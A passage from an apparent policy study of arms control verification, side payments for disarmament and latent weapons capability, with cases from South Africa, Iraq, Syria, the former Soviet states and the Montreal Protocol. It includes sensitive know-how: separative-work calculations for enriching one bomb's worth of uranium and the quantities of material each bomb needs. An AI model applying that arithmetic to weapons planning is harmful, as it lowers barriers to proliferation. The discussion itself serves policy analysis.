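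By September 1993 the IAEA had made 22 inspection missions and more than 150 site inspections, and had interviewed the people who ran the programme. The agency judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the HEU the plant could have produced was "consistent with the amounts declared". This means that two uncertain numbers agreed, which does not rule out missing uranium. The IAEA did not publish the remaining discrepancy, so outsiders cannot judge how close the agreement was. Cochran's estimate relied on a talk Stumpf gave in July 1993 and may not reflect all of the agency's later work.

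Inspectors had to check the weapons separately. After South Africa revealed its bombs in March 1993, they compared Armscor's dismantling records with the AEC's accounts of the HEU it had supplied, and concluded that all of it had been returned. They also matched serial numbers on surviving components to logbooks of each bomb's construction. South Africa would let only two people see the most sensitive papers. The head of the team, Demetrius Perricos, could not read Afrikaans, so he brought a Norwegian colleague who had lived in Dutch-speaking Belgium. The two spent about four days cross-checking documents in a vault.

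### What the inspectors could not check

South Africa dismantled its bombs before any inspector arrived, and the written record was incomplete. Armscor kept brief handwritten lists for the deliverable weapons but none for the first demonstration device or the experimental models. Neither Armscor nor the AEC had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, because they regarded it as ordinary metal. The IAEA could therefore verify only the amount that came back. This gap was tolerable because neither material can fuel a bomb of the kind South Africa built. The AEC also withheld the shipping documents for uranium it had imported without safeguards, to protect the suppliers' identities.

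The IAEA had already given South Africa a favourable report in 1992, while the country was still hiding its weapons programme. On a tip from other governments, inspectors visited the Kalahari site that year and saw a corrugated metal shed standing over one of the two nuclear test shafts. They were told that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. They also visited a building near Pelindaba where the AEC had done early bomb work, and were told that it had been a general-purpose research facility. These answers are hard to reconcile with Stumpf's recollection that South Africa never had to lie. The agency reported that it had "found no evidence" of nuclear testing at the Kalahari site, which was accurate, since South Africa had never tested there.

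South Africa's declaration of nuclear material could be complete even though its account of the material's history was not, because the declared stock included the uranium from the bombs. Perricos told PNNL that the stock was too large to be fuel for the country's one research reactor, and that the inspectors would have had to raise the matter themselves if the government had not confessed.

The inspectors recommended destroying any papers that revealed the design, but only after keeping the archive for three months in case questions came up. Then South African officials and inspectors trucked the papers into the desert and burned them. Perricos's notes went into a safe at the agency. He admits that nobody can guarantee there were no other copies.

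### Iraq destroys its weapons in secret

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and to destroy them under international supervision. Iraq declared some of them, and that summer it secretly destroyed many of the rest, keeping few records, apparently to hide how much it had owned. It admitted part of this destruction in March 1992 but concealed its biological weapons for another three years.

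UN inspectors then had to verify destruction that had already taken place. Missiles were the easiest to check, because the Soviet Union had supplied a known number and their engines leave wreckage. Inspectors accounted for all but two of the 819 imported missiles by digging up fragments and comparing them with the supply records.

Biological weapons were much harder to trace. Inspectors could make a rough equivalent of the uranium balance by tracking growth medium, the food that bacteria need to grow. Iraq had imported almost 40 tonnes of it in 1988, far more than its hospitals could use, and this evidence helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. But the quantity of medium sets only a loose upper limit on the quantity of bacteria. Iraq claimed to have made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and to have destroyed it all in 1991. Blix, who led the UN inspectors by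 2003, told the Security Council that Iraq had offered no convincing evidence of the destruction, but he also warned against concluding that the anthrax still existed. Inspectors could test the soil for traces where Iraq said it had dumped an agent, but they could not tell from the traces how much Iraq had dumped.

The United States and Britain presented these gaps as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched afterwards, found no militarily significant stocks and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It learned that Iraqi scientists had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and not told the UN because they feared his reaction. Iraq had been telling the truth about having no weapons but could not prove it. Better records would have made the American and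 British case for war much harder to argue, though their leaders might have gone to war anyway.

### Syria's changing declaration

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The OPCW verified the destruction of all of it, but the main problem was whether Syria had declared everything. A special OPCW team began checking this in 2014 and found traces of sarin and VX at a military research centre where Syria had not declared any work on them.

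Over the next decade Syria amended its declaration many times, often after inspectors confronted it with new samples. Its officials explained some findings in ways that the OPCW's scientists considered implausible, produced few original documents and at times refused visas to members of the team. By the time Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. The unresolved issues involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

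The new government let the inspectors back in and gave them documents and access to people who had worked in the programme. The OPCW suspects that more than a hundred sites may have been connected to chemical weapons, compared with the 26 that Assad had declared. Undeclared weapons have since been found, which confirms that the OPCW was right to keep the file open. The finds also show how little inspectors could settle with laboratory evidence alone. A trace of sarin on a wall proves that somebody handled it there, but inspectors can't tell from it how much exists elsewhere.

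| Case | Did outsiders watch the destruction? | Records | Physical evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, nuclear | No | Extensive, and kept until inspectors had checked them | The uranium, the tails and numbered parts | The IAEA satisfied within two years |
| Iraq, weapons destroyed secretly in 1991 | No | Few | Good for missiles, poor for anthrax | Doubts until after the 2003 invasion |
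| Syria, chemical | Yes, for the declared stock | Few before 2025 | Traces that contradicted the declaration | Open for more than ten years |

South Africa and Iraq both destroyed weapons without witnesses. The IAEA could still verify South Africa's disarmament because the country had its records and its bombs had contained highly enriched uranium, which survives melting and can be weighed. Weapons like Iraq's can leave less evidence, since anthrax can die in the ground and burned sarin leaves only ordinary salts and gases. A state that destroys such weapons therefore needs witnesses or good records to prove it. CFCs are unusual in that inspectors can detect new production in the air whether or not the producer cooperates.

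Cooperation is harder to judge. South Africa misled inspectors about the Kalahari site but gave them access to everything they asked to see, because it wanted a favourable verdict. Stumpf quotes its standing invitation as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". This access would have been risky if South Africa had been hiding uranium as well as its past activities. Assad's government had more to hide and cooperated less.

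### What changed in the rules

Before 1991 the IAEA mainly checked the material and buildings that states declared. Iraq exploited this by doing secret enrichment work at Tuwaitha, a site where inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors. The agency already had the power to demand a special inspection elsewhere, and its board reaffirmed that power in 1992. After samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, the agency asked in February 1993 to inspect two suspected waste sites there. The government refused, and the next month it announced that it was leaving the NPT. Stumpf (1995) concluded that special inspections easily become confrontational and that voluntary openness works better.

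In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol, which makes part of that openness a legal duty for states that accept it. The former inspectors interviewed by PNNL trace the protocol to their experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. It goes beyond the older safeguards agreements in three main ways:

- States must declare more. Besides nuclear material, they have to report uranium mines, enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and exports of listed items.
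- Inspectors can go to more places. They can visit any building on a declared nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and can ask to see other locations to resolve a question.
- Inspectors can take environmental samples in those places. They wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories can then detect enriched uranium in single particles of dust.

These changes would have made Iraq's secret work at Tuwaitha much harder to hide. They would have helped less in investigating South Africa's past program, because the protocol does not require countries to keep fifteen years of production records and covers nuclear material and fuel-cycle activities rather than bomb components as such. The protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Egypt and Brazil have long declined to, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

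South Africa adopted the protocol in September 2002. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 2014 Belfer Center study by the former IAEA inspector Olli Heinonen, notes that the agency first included the country among the states where it saw no indication of undeclared nuclear material about eight years later. That was almost twenty years after the first inspectors arrived.

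## Who paid for reversal, and did the money matter?

Foreign governments paid for several of the reversals described so far. Suppose a stock of weapons is worth 50 to the country that holds it, and its removal is worth 80 to everyone else. The holder won't give it up for nothing, but both sides gain at any price between 50 and 80. This kind of transfer is called a side payment and can be made in money, fuel, equipment or debt relief.

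If a holder's weapons are worth 50 but the payer doesn't know that, the holder has a reason to claim 70. If the holder was about to scrap the weapons anyway, the payment doesn't affect whether they are scrapped. A holder may also want to disarm but be unable to afford it, in which case the money pays for the work rather than for the holder's consent.

| Scheme | Years | Amount | What it bought |
|---|---|---|---|
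| Nunn-Lugar, long-range nuclear weapons | 1993–2014 | Russia $1,774 million, Ukraine $593 million, Kazakhstan $65 million, Belarus $3 million | Scrapping of missiles, silos, submarines and bombers |
| Nunn-Lugar, Russian chemical weapons | Until 2013 | About $1 billion | Mostly one destruction plant |
| Reactor fuel for Ukraine | From 1994 | 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in the first ten months | Transfer of warheads to Russia |
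| American purchase of Russian weapons uranium | 1993–2013 | About $17 billion | Dilution of 500 tonnes of HEU |
| Project Sapphire | 1994 | Never confirmed | Removal of about 600 kg of HEU from Kazakhstan |
| Multilateral Fund | From 1991 | More than $4 billion | Conversion or closure of factories in developing countries |

### Paying for the work

The Nunn-Lugar programme began in November 1991, when the US Congress let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar figures in the table come from *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Nikitin and Woolf, 2014), a report by Congress's research service. By January 2013 the programme had helped deactivate 7,613 warheads, 910 land-based long-range missiles and 155 heavy bombers. But these totals include weapons that Russia had promised to scrap under the START treaty, so they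 don't show how many Russia would have kept without the money.

Under the 1994 agreement, Russia paid Ukraine in reactor fuel for the uranium in the warheads Ukraine gave up. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) explains that the fuel rods would contain an equivalent amount of uranium, less Russia's costs, and would be shipped at the same time as the warheads. Ukraine had to hand over at least 200 warheads in the first ten months. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to make the first rods, so the United States advanced it $60 million.

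Ukraine also wanted compensation for the tactical warheads it had given up in 1992. Russia agreed to cancel some of Ukraine's gas debt, but only in a private letter, because other former Soviet republics might have asked for the same. The concession cost Russia little because, as an American negotiator had pointed out, Ukraine was too poor to repay most of the debt.

Russia's chemical weapons were a simpler case, since Russia had agreed by treaty to destroy them and said it lacked the money. Most of the American contribution went to a plant at Shchuchye, built to destroy about 5,450 tonnes of nerve agent. A German-led group of European donors built another at Gorny. In 2002 the G8, a group of large economies that then included Russia, promised up to $20 billion over ten years for work of this kind, with half coming from the United States and $2 billion from Russia itself.

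### Buying the uranium

In October 1991 Thomas Neff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that the United States buy highly enriched uranium (HEU) from Soviet warheads and use it as fuel in power stations. The two governments signed an agreement in February 1993. Pavlov and Rybachenkov (2013), in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, describe how Russian plants diluted the HEU by turning it into a gas and mixing it with uranium enriched to only 1.5 per cent. By 2000 the plants were turning 30 tonnes of HEU a year into 900 tonnes of fuel. If the HEU was 90 per cent uranium-235, the mixture came out at about 4.4 per cent, which is right for a reactor and useless for a bomb. American monitors measured the flow and enrichment in the two pipes that fed the mixture and the one that carried it away.

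Neff's scheme supplied about half of the fuel in American nuclear power stations for almost twenty years. Utilities bought the fuel, so the programme had no net cost to American taxpayers, according to the National Security Archive (2014), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Russia earned up to $17 billion, about $13 billion of which went directly to its treasury. The last shipment reached Baltimore on 10 December 2013 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia*, 2013).

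The purchase reduced Russia's stock of bomb material but not its capacity to make more. Russia insisted on doing the dilution at home, and its enrichment plants kept running to produce the uranium enriched to 1.5 per cent for the mixture, which was part of the deal's appeal to Moscow.

Project Sapphire was much smaller. The Ulba metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan had made fuel for Soviet submarines, and almost 600 kilograms of HEU remained there after the work stopped. By 1993 the plant was close to bankruptcy and its workers had gone months without pay. Kassenova (2022), in *Project Sapphire*, recounts how the plant's director approached Andy Weber, an American diplomat, that September. In December Weber received a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos." A team of 31 Americans spent about four weeks in the autumn of 1994 packing the uranium into 448 containers, and American military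 aircraft flew it out in November.

Neither government has disclosed the price. Time's *Sapphire's Hot Glow* quoted an unnamed Pentagon source who estimated it at about $100 million in cash and other help, while RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* gives only "tens of millions". At the average price Russia received for its HEU, about $34,000 a kilogram, the Kazakh uranium would have been worth roughly $20 million. If Time's source was right, the United States paid about five times that, presumably to keep the uranium away from other buyers. American officials believed that Iranian agents were searching the region for nuclear material. At the plant, the Americans found crates of beryllium, a metal used in some warheads, addressed to Tehran.

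### Paying the difference

The Multilateral Fund, set up under the Montreal Protocol in 1990, pays developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, meaning only the extra cost of switching. For example, if a fridge factory needed $600,000 of new equipment, $100,000 of training and $80,000 more for chemicals while it adjusted, but the new process saved $30,000 elsewhere, the fund would pay $750,000. It would pay less if the factory had been about to replace its old machines anyway.

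Richer countries contribute roughly in proportion to their assessed share of the UN budget, which limits arguments about who should pay. Seven developing and seven richer countries sit on the committee that approves the projects, and a decision needs a majority of each group. The committee also paid to close entire industries. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million and India $82 million to end CFC production in yearly steps by 2010, with each instalment depending on proof that output had fallen.

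### Did the money change anyone's decision?

South Africa disarmed without any payment, so money is not always necessary. Kazakhstan had also largely decided to disarm before it discussed how much aid it would receive. President Nazarbayev promised in a letter of 19 May 1992 to remove all nuclear weapons within seven years. National Security Archive documents show that he asked Senators Nunn and Lugar about Kazakhstan's share of US aid that November. Lugar mentioned $100 million to $200 million for destroying silos and missiles. Congress eventually provided about $65 million for that purpose in Kazakhstan.

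Nikitin and Woolf say that promises of American aid helped persuade Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up their nuclear weapons. Their source is a 1995 publication by the Defense Department, which ran the aid programme and had an interest in crediting it. For Kazakhstan, Kassenova gives most weight to trust between the Kazakh and American governments and to a choice Kazakhstan had already made. The National Interest's *Celebrating the Success of Project Sapphire* starts with public anger about nuclear testing. Even so, Nazarbayev needed foreign investment, and good relations with Washington may have been worth more to him than any grant.

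Kazakhstan's decision to be a non-nuclear state did not settle who would get the uranium at Ulba. Kazakhstan had no use for it, and Russia did not want it back. The money probably determined where the uranium went and how soon.

Of the three cases, Ukraine is the strongest evidence that payment had an effect, although other factors also mattered. At first Washington refused to release aid until Ukraine's parliament had ratified the treaties. In June 1993 it offered to start as soon as Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles, and that summer Ukraine removed them from 20 SS-19s. Those missiles were close to the end of their service life, so Ukraine gave up little. Russia had also offered reactor fuel in the talks that collapsed in September 1993, so compensation was not enough by itself. Getting Ukraine to sign also took American involvement and security assurances, but it is hard to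 imagine the parliament accepting the deal with no compensation at all.

Pifer, who worked on these negotiations, credits American money with "easing solutions" once the main interests overlapped. He also suspects that Washington's fixation on the warheads in 1992 and 1993 led Ukrainians to see them as a more valuable bargaining chip.

The evidence that money mattered is better for Russian uranium. Russia didn't have to dilute it, and could have kept its options open by storing it. WGBH's *Megatons to Megawatts* (2013) reports that the Russians couldn't afford to guard the material but were still reluctant to part with it, and did so for the money. Nearly a million people worked in the Russian nuclear industry without earning a living wage.

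Some Russians thought the price was too low. Critics called the agreement's terms daylight robbery, and in 1999 nationalists in the Russian parliament held a hearing on leaving it. Vladimir Rybachenkov, who later co-wrote the history cited above, defended the agreement there for the foreign ministry. He argued that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of HEU and that its nuclear industry badly needed the dollars. Parliament rejected the proposal to withdraw.

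China and India had refused to join the Montreal Protocol without the Multilateral Fund. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if both joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992. They may have been bluffing, and the protocol's trade restrictions gave them another reason to join, but no other case has such a clear sequence of demand, payment and agreement. Russia did not qualify as a developing country, so a separate World Bank scheme helped pay to close its CFC plants in 2000.

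### Late money and wasted money

American aid was often slow. Removing the uranium from Ulba took fourteen months from the director's first approach, while it sat behind what RFE/RL calls an antique-looking padlock. In ADST's *Operation Sapphire* (2020), an oral history, the American diplomat Janet Bogue recalls that her own government was the obstacle. Washington did nothing for a month after the December note, and some officials wanted to save trouble by letting Russia take the uranium. The American and Ukrainian governments disagreed for years about how to destroy the fuel-filled motors of Ukraine's SS-24 missiles, and in 2014 the United States was still paying to store 160 of the motors.

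Congress also delayed the work. *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2001), an earlier report by its research service, describes members who doubted that every project helped American security or that Russia was committed to the work. Congress blocked construction money for Shchuchye around that time. Construction began in March 2003, and the plant started destroying weapons in March 2009. The doubts were fair, since aid can free a government to spend its own money on new weapons, but the delay left thousands of tonnes of nerve agent in old depots for several more years.

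The uranium purchase nearly collapsed over payment for part of each delivery. Each delivery had two prices, one for the enrichment work and one for the natural uranium that an ordinary producer would have needed to make the same fuel. A 1996 American law privatised the company buying the fuel and restricted sales of the natural uranium, so the company could no longer pay for that part. Deliveries stopped for more than six months before a settlement in March 1999 let Russia take back an equivalent amount of natural uranium.

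Paying too much can be worse than paying late, because it can give producers a reason to make more of what the money is meant to eliminate. The best-known example is HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms as waste when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn credits by burning the gas. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, and companies in richer countries bought them to meet their emissions limits. One tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

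Here is what that meant for an imaginary factory, using prices close to those of the late 2000s:

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| HCFC-22 produced | 10,000 tonnes |
| HFC-23 waste, at 3 per cent | 300 tonnes |
| Credits earned | 3.51 million |
| Income from credits, at €10 each | €35.1 million |
| Cost of burning the waste, at €0.20 per credit | €0.7 million |
| Income from selling the HCFC-22, at €1,000 a tonne | €10 million |

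An extra tonne of HCFC-22 would earn the factory €1,000 from the customer and €3,510 from credits for its waste, so it would be worth making even without a buyer. Better-run equipment could halve the waste, but the factory would then lose about €17.5 million a year. The extra output would also work against the Montreal Protocol's phase-out of HCFCs.

The mechanism's rules limited the damage by covering only older factories and capping each factory's credits according to its past output and a waste rate of 3 per cent. This removed the incentive to produce beyond the cap but left a strong incentive to keep producing up to it. In a 2011 paper in *Climate Policy*, Lambert Schneider found that two factories produced less HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant in periods when they could not claim credits. In *Nature* in 2007, Michael Wara estimated that the credits would cost €4.6 billion by 2012, while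 paying directly for the equipment to burn the gas would have cost less than €100 million. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

The Multilateral Fund avoids this problem by paying a factory's costs once instead of rewarding it for each tonne. It also refuses to pay for converting factories built after a cut-off date, July 1995 for CFCs and September 2007 for HCFCs, so no one has a reason to build a factory just to be paid to convert it. But a one-time payment doesn't deter production indefinitely. CFC-11 production reappeared in China a few years after the industry had officially closed, when the fund had no instalments left to withhold.

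### Russia stops taking the money

By 2012 Russia could afford to pay for its own disarmament. That October, Russian officials said they were prepared to let the agreement that gave Nunn-Lugar its legal basis expire the following June. Money was only part of the reason. American rules required the Defense Department to check that recipients were using its equipment properly, which meant sending people to sensitive Russian military sites. Russia considered this unfair because it had no matching right to visit American sites.

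The agreement expired in June 2013, ending American help with scrapping missiles, guarding warheads and destroying chemical weapons. A narrower arrangement signed that month let the two countries keep working together on civilian nuclear sites, but without Russia's defence ministry. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, members of Congress tried to block the remaining funds, and that December Russian officials told the Americans that Russia would end most of the joint work.

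Russia also chose not to renew the uranium sale. Its nuclear corporation, Rosatom, said Russia's power industry would need the remaining highly enriched uranium. A Rosatom spokesman quoted in The Moscow Times' *Uranium Shipment Signals End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal* added that uranium prices were low after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and asked why Russia should do more when no other country had diluted 500 tonnes.

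Russia's later actions are some of the best evidence of what the money had done. Russia kept destroying its chemical weapons, as the convention required, and finished in 2017 without American aid. But it stopped selling diluted weapons uranium, which no treaty required it to sell, while it still had several hundred tonnes of highly enriched uranium in its stores.

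## What survives when the hardware is gone?

A country that scraps a weapon still has the people who built it, and often the material and factories they used. With this latent capability, it could rebuild the weapon. How fast it could do so depends partly on its people's skills, and researchers disagree about how easily a country loses them.

### Can a country forget how to build a bomb?

In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Their article, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), separates explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge. Riding a bicycle takes tacit knowledge, since most people who can do it could not write instructions that would teach a child. Such a skill is lost when its last practitioners die, even if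 textbooks and drawings survive. If nobody designed or made nuclear weapons for about two generations, MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest, even a country with all the old drawings would have to invent much of the process again.

Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, needed far more people than its founders expected. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries, but within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists already understood most of the nuclear theory when they arrived, but they had underestimated practical work, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and making dozens of detonators fire at the same instant.

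MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One veteran tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but failed because, he said, "It's too dynamic." Factory work also depended on skill. In one process, workers had to see a metal surface turn shiny and then slightly hazy before bonding it, and no instrument could judge this as well as they could.

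These witnesses had a reason to exaggerate, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and wanted to show that only tests kept their skills alive. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge. This makes the testimony more credible, although experts in any trade may overestimate how much of it others could not learn from a book.

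Countries that tried to copy a bomb provide evidence that does not depend on the designers' opinions:

| Country | What it started with | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A diagram and detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs | A test after four years, slightly longer than the Americans took |
| Britain | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory | A test after five years, with a design that changed twice |
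| Pakistan | Reportedly, a Chinese design that had already worked in a test | Several years to master implosion, which squeezes the core with explosives |
| Iraq | Imported furnaces, presses and computer programs | No bomb by 1991, after about fifteen years |

The British could not stop their explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with PVC tape. Iraq bought much of the right equipment but lacked skilled staff. Its planned bomb was so close to a chain reaction that one inspector suggested a fall from a desk might set it off.

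This evidence is limited because all four countries also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, which may have taken most of the time. Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can separate producing the material from designing the bomb, and they warn against claiming that the design takes a country a certain number of years. South Africa waited two years for its first uranium core, which suggests that material was the slower part for a simple gun-type weapon.

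MacKenzie and Spinardi make other concessions. Everyone now knows that a bomb can work, so a new team would not give up after early failures. Nuclear power stations and makers of anti-tank weapons keep some of the necessary skills in use. A government that wanted only a crude bomb might also avoid much of the work. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* adds that South Africa had done this to some extent.

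The best counter-evidence on design comes from a 1960s experiment at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory picked three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. In under three years they produced a plutonium implosion design that experts considered workable. They built nothing themselves, because to test a component they described the test on paper and weapons scientists sent back the results. They never had to cast an explosive or machine plutonium, so the experiment shows that beginners can design a bomb from books but gives little evidence of whether they could make one.

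### The material nobody could make

The United States accidentally tested the tacit-knowledge argument when it decided in 2000 to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles, and needed more of a classified material code-named Fogbank. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and the factory was gone except for a small pilot plant.

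The NNSA recognised the problem at the start. It planned to open a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to look for an easier substitute. The factory opened about a year late, the pilot plant lost its funding for a time, and the NNSA shelved the substitute until 2007. The Navy had preferred Fogbank because it had a record in nuclear tests. In March 2007 the final batches of Fogbank were found to be faulty, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The failure cost $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing production and $23 million on the substitute. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant on standby, partly so that its technicians would keep their skills.

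Engineers had rebuilt the process from historical records, as The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts. A 2009 Los Alamos article traced the fault to an impurity that the finished product needed. The old raw material had contained it, but modern cleaning equipment removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so strictly speaking no tacit knowledge was lost. But the case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that people who follow the old instructions may not get the old product.

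Some critics thought officials were making too much of the loss. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* notes that people had used Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads, when the problem needed only some attention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American campaign group, replied to press reports of vanishing expertise that the auditors had found bad management instead. The auditors found both, but their dates support the critics' explanation of the delay. The factory opened around March 2006, and the NNSA was making good Fogbank by spring 2008, according to a statement reported by the Center. Relearning the process therefore took about the two years that the NNSA had originally allowed.

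The NNSA also had money, working laboratories and a pilot plant, none of which a fully disarmed country would have. The Fogbank case is better evidence that a country can lose a process within about fifteen years than that it would take long to recover one.

American laboratories have had the same worry about their designers since nuclear testing stopped in 1992. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described a secret archive in which scientists were writing down what they knew before they retired. *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* (Fialka, 2000) reported that the designer John Richter was credited with 42 tested warheads when he left Los Alamos, while China had tested 45 in total. New designers learn from simulations, laboratory experiments and old test data. Gusterson (2005) reports that even a new glue in an ageing weapon can frighten a design team.

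During a pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, American weapons designers came to trust their calculations more as senior colleagues left. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected weapons that used tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion.

### Anthrax by the book

Biological weapons may depend even more on tacit knowledge, because microbes react to small changes in handling. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). In the early 1980s the Soviet military sent a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, the instructions for an anthrax weapon that other Soviet sites had already developed. It also sent experienced staff, but the plant still needed about five years to get the weapon into production.

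Iraq's biological weapons program had money, imported equipment and scientists trained abroad. But by 1991 its anthrax was still a crude liquid, in bombs that would probably have destroyed much of it on impact. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts much of the blame on management. Secrecy kept teams from sharing what they learned, and frightened scientists hid their failures. Skill is therefore harder to transfer than one would expect from the number of trained people.

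Her cases are about weapons that meet military requirements, and smaller attacks need much less. In 2001 somebody posted a few grams of dried anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI blamed a US Army scientist who had worked with anthrax for decades, although a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, one experienced scientist had the skill that Iraq's programme lacked.

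### What South Africa kept

South Africa burned its weapons documents but kept its uranium and its engineers. A burned drawing passes the IAEA's test because restoring it would be no faster than making a new one, but the person who made the original could replace it fairly quickly.

The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2015 that about 220 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium remained in a vault at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, enough for about four bombs of the type South Africa built, which used roughly 55 kilograms each. The United States had repeatedly asked South Africa to give it up. South Africa used some of the original stock to make medical isotopes, but the reactor and production process have since switched to low-enriched uranium, so the country has little use for what is left. In November 2007 armed men broke into the site and shot an employee,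 but they did not reach the uranium.

The people were harder to keep track of than the material. In 1994 a group of bomb workers whom Armscor had laid off threatened to reveal what they knew unless it paid them more. A more serious case involved Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment and secretly sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Around 2000 his network ordered the pipework that would feed uranium gas into Libya's centrifuges and draw it out. An engineering company near Johannesburg built it, and some of the people involved had earlier worked on or supplied South Africa's own enrichment plants. Police found the system in September 2004, packed in eleven shipping containers.

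Libya had also bought centrifuge parts and drawings of a Chinese bomb from the network, but it had few engineers who could use them. When it renounced the programme in December 2003, it was still far from a working enrichment plant. This fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, while South Africa's engineers could still do the work ten years after the country dismantled its bombs.

### States that could build a bomb

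Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published the first large dataset on nuclear latency in 2015. They counted a country as latent if it had a plant, even a laboratory-sized one, that could enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries had such a plant, and only ten of them went on to get the bomb. Brazil, for example, ended a secret military programme around 1990 and still enriches uranium.

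An enrichment plant can shorten the road to a bomb a great deal, because most of the effort goes into the early stages. Engineers measure that effort in separative work units. Each kilogram of uranium has a value that depends on *x*, its share of uranium-235:

*V*(*x*) = (1 − 2*x*) × ln((1 − *x*)/*x*)

The work done is the total value of the enriched uranium and the waste, minus the total value of the feed. Twenty-eight kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent contain about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA's rough figure for one bomb. The calculation gives:

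| Starting material | Feed needed | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, with waste at 0.3 per cent | about 6,100 kg | about 5,400 units |
| Reactor fuel at 4.5 per cent, with waste at 0.711 per cent | about 650 kg | about 1,300 units |

Reactor fuel has already had about three-quarters of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material. An enrichment plant that supplies one large power station performs about 120,000 units of this work a year, so in theory it could do the remaining 1,300 needed for one bomb in four days. In practice, operators would need longer to rearrange the centrifuges, and inspectors would probably notice. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb at about a year. By July 2024 the American secretary of state put it at one or two weeks. Neither figure includes the time needed to build the bomb.

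Fuhrmann and Tkach found that latent countries were less likely to become targets in military disputes. That may be partly because countries that can afford enrichment or reprocessing plants tend to be rich or have strong allies. In 2017, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found less consistent benefits and some costs, such as foreign pressure. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann argues that latency can deter enemies if a country also shows restraint, but can provoke an attack if it seems to be racing for a bomb. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) adds that a country with too little technology cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb, while one with too much cannot credibly promise to stop.

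Fuhrmann and Tkach count plants but not people or stored uranium. South Africa closed its last large enrichment plant in the 1990s, but its stored highly enriched uranium puts it closer to building a simple bomb than some countries with a small laboratory plant. Israel, at least, seems to think people matter. When it attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, it bombed the plants and also killed more than a dozen scientists.

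### Paying the scientists to stay

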